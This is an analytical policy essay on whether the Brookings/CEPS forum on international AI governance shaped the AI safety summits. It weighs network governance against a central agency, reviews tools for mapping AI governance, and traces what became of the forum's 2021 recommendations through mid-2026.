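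ICANN is also a poor example for opponents of central bodies, because internet names work only if everyone relies on the same master list. The internet is mostly distributed but has central coordination where it needs it. Even the Carnegie Endowment, which expects many institutions to govern AI, treats cyberspace as a warning of how conflict between major powers can fragment a system.

Kerry and colleagues also argue that connected networks spread information faster, including information about AI risks. They cite Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of points it connects. Among *n* institutions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 institutions have 45 possible links and 20 have 190. The argument is plausible, but the formula counts only possible connections. It gives a careful safety evaluation and a misleading press release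 the same weight, and it leaves out the quality of the governance and the staff time that each link requires. Possible conflicts also increase with the number of pairs, so 20 sets of rules have 190 pairs that could contradict each other.

### The costs of having no centre

The Carnegie Endowment thinks a "regime complex", its term for overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them, suits AI, but it lists drawbacks that include duplication and gaps that nobody notices. Kerry and colleagues reply that overlapping efforts serve as "natural experiments", some of which will succeed while others fail. They have one decent example in GPAI, which shared many members and experts with the OECD until the two combined their work in 2024. But that was four years after GPAI's launch, and experiments are only informative if someone compares the results, a job that Kerry and colleagues don't assign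 to anyone.

Governments can also take an issue to whichever forum has the weakest requirements, which is called forum shopping. The Carnegie Endowment expects this especially between rivals such as the US and China. Meltzer and Kerry came close to recommending it in 2021, when they advised Washington to "play the field". A central agency would not fully solve the problem, because governments can refuse to join. India, Israel and Pakistan, for instance, never signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The Carnegie Endowment recommends agreeing on shared principles early and including rivals on some issues, as Britain did when it invited China to Bletchley. This seems sensible, but it depends on goodwill, and forum shopping is attractive when goodwill is lacking.

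The burden on small states is a harder objection to answer, since every additional forum requires delegates and preparation. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's advisory body, found that seven countries were parties to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none. Kerry and colleagues point out that 49 governments beyond the G7 had joined a Friends Group supporting the Hiroshima code, and that the main international committee on AI standards has members from 59 countries. They also want wider access to both. But governments in the Friends Group endorsed a code the G7 had already written. A single agency would at least let a small country send one delegation to one place and vote there.

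The most serious objection to the network is its lack of enforcement. Defenders can reply that governments enforce the rules through national law, and that a central agency would depend on governments too. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the US and China have vetoes. But its inspectors can visit a site and report what they find, and nobody in the AI network has a comparable right across borders. Amodei told the UN that states need evaluation systems through which they can "verify each other's commitments". A specialised inspection body could do this within a distributed system, without controlling standards, research or development aid. Kerry and colleagues don't propose one, although it would meet much of the case for an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

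### A map for the network

If nobody directs the network, the people who use it at least need to know what is in it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, has drafted a guide with Microsoft, a donor to both of the forum's hosts. The forum discussed the draft, Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, on 26 April 2026. It contains three tools:

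- The **AI Governance Stack** sorts instruments by how abstract they are. International declarations are at the top, laws are in the middle and detailed industry standards are at the bottom.
- The **AI Governance Map** plots those layers against subjects such as transparency and safety. A subject with many laws but few technical standards would stand out as a gap.
- **Anchors and hooks** describe how instruments connect. An anchor is a foundation for other efforts, and a hook builds from an anchor to another layer or subject.

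According to *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), the stack grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025. The number of possible pairs of layers, the quantity behind Metcalfe's law, rose from 28 to 105. The count of layers depends partly on how the drafters divided the field, and the forum asked participants which layers to add or merge.

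The draft's main example is the HAIP reporting framework, which has 39 questions for companies. A ministry writing guidance on AI risk for local businesses could use the framework as an anchor, borrowing its questions on identifying and evaluating risks instead of inventing its own. The framework can also serve as a hook, connecting a voluntary code to a binding law. For example, one of its questions covers how companies tell users that content comes from AI, and the EU AI Act imposes legal duties on the same subject. A company selling a chatbot in both Japan and the EU could use its answer as a first draft of its European paperwork.

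The connection is weaker in practice. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports that companies and other organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten combined these with details of particular models, and only one focused mainly on specific models. A European regulator will usually need to know about the particular system on sale. Most reports also didn't clearly distinguish existing safeguards from planned ones. The connection can give a company shared headings and vocabulary, but it can't supply the evidence the law requires. This criticism is more credible because Kerry, Meltzer and two other forum authors helped write the study.

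### Anchors, standards and laws

Participants in the April dialogue did not think the number of instruments was a problem in itself, but they warned against "anchor inflation", where so many frameworks are treated as fundamental that a company or ministry no longer knows which one to follow. They thought the OECD's principles and its definition of AI came closest to a universal anchor. Limiting the number of anchors would bring back some of the hierarchy that a distributed system is supposed to avoid, since someone must decide which texts the others should be based on.

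One participant distinguished interoperability from compatibility. Interoperability applies to technical systems that must interpret shared information in the same way. Two AI agents, for example, may need a common protocol for using software tools. Two laws only need to be compatible, meaning that a company can obey both even though they embody different policies. If officials confuse interoperability with compatibility, they may present a political choice as a technical necessity. The 2025 paper makes that confusion more likely by using "interoperability" for everything from technical standards to the alignment of national laws.

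Participants also argued about whether technical standards should include human-rights requirements. Some feared that this would make standards political and destroy the agreement behind them, while others thought that standards writers could not ignore rights and constitutional commitments. Yet according to Tanner and colleagues, participants thought that countries had similar goals and diverged mostly in language and infrastructure. If so, the claim that governments' interests differ too much for a common institution is weakest for the forum's own members, and depends mainly on China and other countries outside the group.

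## Did the forum shape the AI summits?

Since 2023, governments have built much of the loose network that the forum favours. Whether the forum contributed depends on what counts as influence. The strongest evidence would be a decision-maker or official text naming the forum as a source. Connections, such as the same people working on both sides or a dialogue taking place shortly before a decision, are weaker evidence. Parallels are weaker still, because two groups can move in the same direction for separate reasons. The evidence for the forum's influence consists of one minister's praise, many connections and several parallels, but the OECD or the European Commission is usually a better explanation for the parallels.

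### One minister's praise

The forum launched its 2021 report at a Brookings event on technology and democratic values. Nadine Dorries, then Britain's secretary of state for digital affairs, called it "excellent" and a "helpful step in [the] process" of building cooperation on AI, according to Brookings' *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies*. Officials from Australia, Canada and the United States then discussed it on a panel with representatives of IBM and Twitter. Britain held the G7 presidency that year, so the report reached people who could act on it.

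But politicians tend to be polite at launches, and Brookings records no promise from Dorries to adopt any of the fifteen recommendations. Brookings has updated the forum's main page since Elham Tabassi became a co-leader in 2025, but the page still quotes Dorries and cites no later endorsement.

Web searches turn up no government, G7, OECD or summit document that names the forum, although a thorough search of official archives might find one. The Chatham House rule may partly explain this, since it bars officials from saying who gave them an idea at a dialogue, but they can still cite the forum's published papers.

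Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible for the Bletchley summit, did not mention the forum when she spoke at Brookings on 13 November 2023, eleven days after the summit closed. In the transcript, Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), she lists the earlier work that the summit was meant to add to: the Hiroshima process, GPAI, the OECD and the UN. Perhaps she didn't think an unofficial dialogue belonged on a list of official ones, but her account gives no reason to think that the forum mattered to the summit's design.

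### Dialogues before decisions

The forum's calendar fits the official one closely.

| Forum activity | Nearby event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: presentation on the Hiroshima process | G7 code of conduct, 30 October; Bletchley summit, 1–2 November | 13 and 15 days |
| 9 May 2024: discussion of AI safety institutes | Seoul summit, 21–22 May | 12 days |
| 15 November 2024: another discussion of the institutes | First meeting of the institutes' network, 20 November | 5 days |
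| 10 February 2025: paper on network governance | Paris summit, 10–11 February | None |

At the October 2023 dialogue, participants ranked the areas where they thought governments most needed to cooperate, and then heard the presentation on Hiroshima. The G7 issued its guiding principles and code thirteen days later, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Participants were more likely learning about the code than shaping it, because the G7 had been at work since May and there was very little time left to change a text that several governments must approve. A remark at the dialogue could still have reached the drafters, since Britain, Canada, Japan, the US and the EU took part in both processes.

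A simpler explanation for the close dates is also possible, which is that a group holding four policy dialogues a year on topical subjects will often hold one just before a related event. At the Brookings event with Donelan, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said that the Bletchley summit had pushed governments to "get their act together". The White House issued its executive order on AI and the G7 published its code in the same week.

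The network of AI safety institutes has a stronger connection to the forum. Center for AI Policy's *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists ten founding members. They are the forum's seven governments plus France, Kenya and South Korea. Forum participants discussed the institutes shortly before governments agreed in Seoul to create the network, and again five days before it first met, in San Francisco. New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) marked that meeting with a call to involve more than technical experts.

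However, Britain and the United States had announced their institutes around the time of Bletchley, six months before the forum's first recorded session on them. The forum and the network probably share members because Brookings and CEPS had invited rich democracies with large AI sectors, which were also the countries most likely to set up institutes. Tabassi is a personal link between the forum and the American institute, but she moved from government to Brookings in 2025, after the network had formed.

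### A hopeful view of Bletchley, and the turn in Paris

In Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (October 2024), forum co-founder Joshua Meltzer and Paul Triolo praised the summit process for linking national institutes, meeting regularly and including companies and civil society. They considered the institutes the process's most concrete result so far. But the institutes were not regulators, and they still had to agree on how to test models and how much risk was too much.

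Meltzer and Triolo also found that the safety commitments sixteen companies had made in Seoul were less specific than the White House's earlier voluntary commitments, which covered watermarks for AI-generated content and red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. They liked one new element, the companies' agreement to define thresholds of "intolerable" risk and not to deploy models that exceeded them. A Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed, although China's government had not joined the Seoul Declaration.

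The article does not mention the forum, so Meltzer was not claiming credit on its behalf. He and Triolo called the process "somewhat fragile", named the coming US election as a turning point, and thought success would depend on keeping the summits focused on safety.

*Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) describes how the Paris summit turned from safety towards adoption and investment. Emmanuel Macron called it "a time for innovation and acceleration", and the US and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

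The forum authors' network paper can't have persuaded the summit's organisers, because it was published as the summit opened and their website already stated that "one single governance initiative is not the answer", a line Kerry and colleagues quote. The French hosts and the forum's authors agreed on how AI governance should be structured, but this made little difference to the outcome because the dispute in Paris was over how much governments should worry about safety.

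The International AI Summit in Brussels, which the forum helps to curate, is a conference run by the events company Forum Global and is unrelated to the intergovernmental series. At the December 2025 edition, Andrew Wyckoff moderated a panel with officials from the European Commission, the OECD, the WTO, Japan and Brazil, according to Forum Europe. The panel is good evidence of access to officials, but it does not show whether any of them changed a policy as a result.

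### What became of four recommendations

Even if the forum's influence was mostly informal, it might still be visible in government actions. Four of the 2021 recommendations are specific enough to compare with what governments later did.

**A common definition of AI (R3)** came closest to success. In November 2023, OECD members adopted a revised definition covering any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI use nearly the same words. The forum had recommended this kind of broad, technology-neutral definition. But Kerry and colleagues had based R3 partly on "the work under way in the OECD expert groups" and wrote that convergence had already partly begun. The OECD had also published an earlier definition in 2019. The forum may have made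 officials more comfortable with the OECD's wording, but it is easy to imagine the same result without it.

**A risk-based approach (R4)** also spread. In December 2022 the US and the EU published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management, which covered shared terminology, standards and measurement tools but no common risk classes. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024. Again, this work had started before the forum's report. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, six months before the report, and the EU and US put AI measurement on their joint agenda in September 2021.

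Andrea Renda and Rosanna Fanni, two of the report's authors, had a more direct way to influence the AI Act than the forum. They worked on a study that the Commission ordered to support its impact assessment of the law. If their ideas affected the Act, they probably did so through that study. The forum's influence is generally hard to judge because its authors are well-connected and would have had some influence anyway.

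On 7 December 2022, less than a week after the roadmap came out, forum participants reviewed progress on the 2021 recommendations, according to Brookings. The published summary omits their conclusions, which would have been the closest thing to the forum's own assessment of its record.

**Redlines (R5)** became law in only one of the seven jurisdictions, the EU. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and cover social scoring, some kinds of manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, among other uses. The Commission had proposed banning social scoring by public authorities before the forum recommended a ban, and EU legislators later extended it to companies. R5 called for a list that all seven governments would agree on, but they have not published one.

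A much wider group had meanwhile accepted the forum's main example. In November 2021, a month after the report, UNESCO's members, including China, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The text is not binding, and China does not necessarily follow it, but China's acceptance is a problem for the forum's recommendation, which was supposed to set democracies apart from China. The forum also can't be responsible for the UNESCO text, because UNESCO had begun drafting it well before the forum's report came out.

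Redlines came up again in September 2025, when more than 200 prominent figures asked governments to agree on international redlines by the end of 2026. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. These dangers are very different from the social scoring and surveillance that R5 was about, and the campaign more plausibly grew out of worries about advanced AI than out of a 2021 report on regulatory cooperation.

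**A joint platform for sandboxes (R7)** has not appeared, although many countries now run their own sandboxes. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) describes the problem the forum had hoped to solve. Most sandboxes cover only one jurisdiction, so a company may have to enter several and could get different results from each. The paper mentions suggestions for a cross-border framework, but only as something to explore.

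The paper also gives a discouraging example from finance, where regulators had already set up an international network to test products across borders. Only two companies had been able to join its sandbox, because the legal systems were hard to reconcile. Governments might solve this by recognising each other's results, as WTO rules encourage them to do with product tests. But those rules apply to technical regulations, and sandboxes don't normally count as such. The EU has planned common procedures for its members' AI sandboxes, which is easier because they all apply the same law.

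The shared repository of sandboxes in R7 did not depend on any of this, and Kerry and colleagues suggested that the OECD could expand its existing role to monitor such work. Of the four recommendations, only this one asked governments for something they were not already doing, and it has had the least visible effect. This would be expected if the forum was better at identifying what governments already planned to do than at changing their plans.

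### The missing subject

The forum's early agenda barely covered the summits' main subject, testing advanced AI models for severe risks such as help with building weapons or loss of human control. None of the fifteen recommendations that Kerry and colleagues made in 2021 concerns such testing. The seven topics they proposed for future dialogues, which included data governance, standards and a possible AI trade agreement, don't cover it either. R9 recommended that governments cooperate on audits, but as a way to oversee AI products already spreading through the economy.

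At Bletchley, by contrast, companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Governments also commissioned an international scientific report, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, on the risks. At Brookings, Donelan called the focus on the most capable models "the missing piece of the puzzle" that other international efforts had left out.

The forum deserves little blame for this omission, because its 2021 report appeared thirteen months before ChatGPT, when few diplomats were thinking about such risks. But the omission counts strongly against the idea that the forum shaped the summits. The discussions of bias and disinformation at Bletchley had some common ground with the forum's work, and Donelan, like the forum, rejected a global regulator, but the summit's distinctive contribution came from elsewhere.

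The summits' influence on the forum is easier to see. Forum participants began discussing safety institutes after governments had created them, and by July 2026 they generally agreed that the world needed independent evaluators beyond the institutes. Several wanted continuous assessment, because a model can change after its release. The organisers named evaluation capacity, which they had left off the list five years earlier, as a possible subject for future dialogues.

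### The summer of 2026

The dialogue of 23 July 2026 reviewed a busy six weeks. On 6 and 7 July, all 193 UN members had met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Before the meeting, governments ranked building skills and capacity as their top priority, while most other groups ranked safety first. Some forum participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance. Others found it abstract and noted that the UN had so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

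The Hiroshima process, the G7 effort in which the forum's authors had been most involved, fared worse. At the forum's October 2025 conference, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, had called the process's reporting framework and the safety institute network key to building consensus, according to Brookings. An update to the framework came out alongside a G7 ministers' meeting in May 2026. But the leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June did not mention the process, as Tanner and colleagues point out. The leaders concentrated on child safety, supply chains and infrastructure, and had lunch with AI executives.

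The framework therefore continues as a technical project with less visible political support. It is the most promising place to look for the forum's influence, because people who wrote for the forum had helped study the first company reports. If the May update made changes that only they had requested in their study, that would be decent evidence of influence. No public statement from the G7 or the OECD is known to credit them.

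The institutes' network has also survived, but its members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describe its work as measurement, evaluation and science. CAISI, the renamed American institute, signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The next month, a presidential order gave the Treasury and security agencies the lead on early access to advanced models and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the two arrangements would connect.

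The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules by 16 months, although its transparency rules took effect in August as planned. The postponed rules, which include requirements for hiring software, are the part of the Act closest to R4. The leading example of a full risk-based law is therefore only partly in operation for now.

Meanwhile, the US and China were building groups of their own. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, grew to 24 signatories in June, including the EU. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Several forum participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan, and speakers described the Chinese body as more of an "optics exercise". Participants also feared that the two groups would lead people to treat AI governance as a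 contest between two blocs.

One speaker thought the UN could at best act like an orchestra's conductor, coordinating existing institutions without creating new frameworks. Kerry, Meltzer and their colleagues had been writing something very similar since 2024. The Chatham House rule conceals the speaker's identity. If the speaker was an official from one of the seven governments, the remark might be a sign that the forum's argument had caught on, but it could equally have come from someone who had held that view all along.
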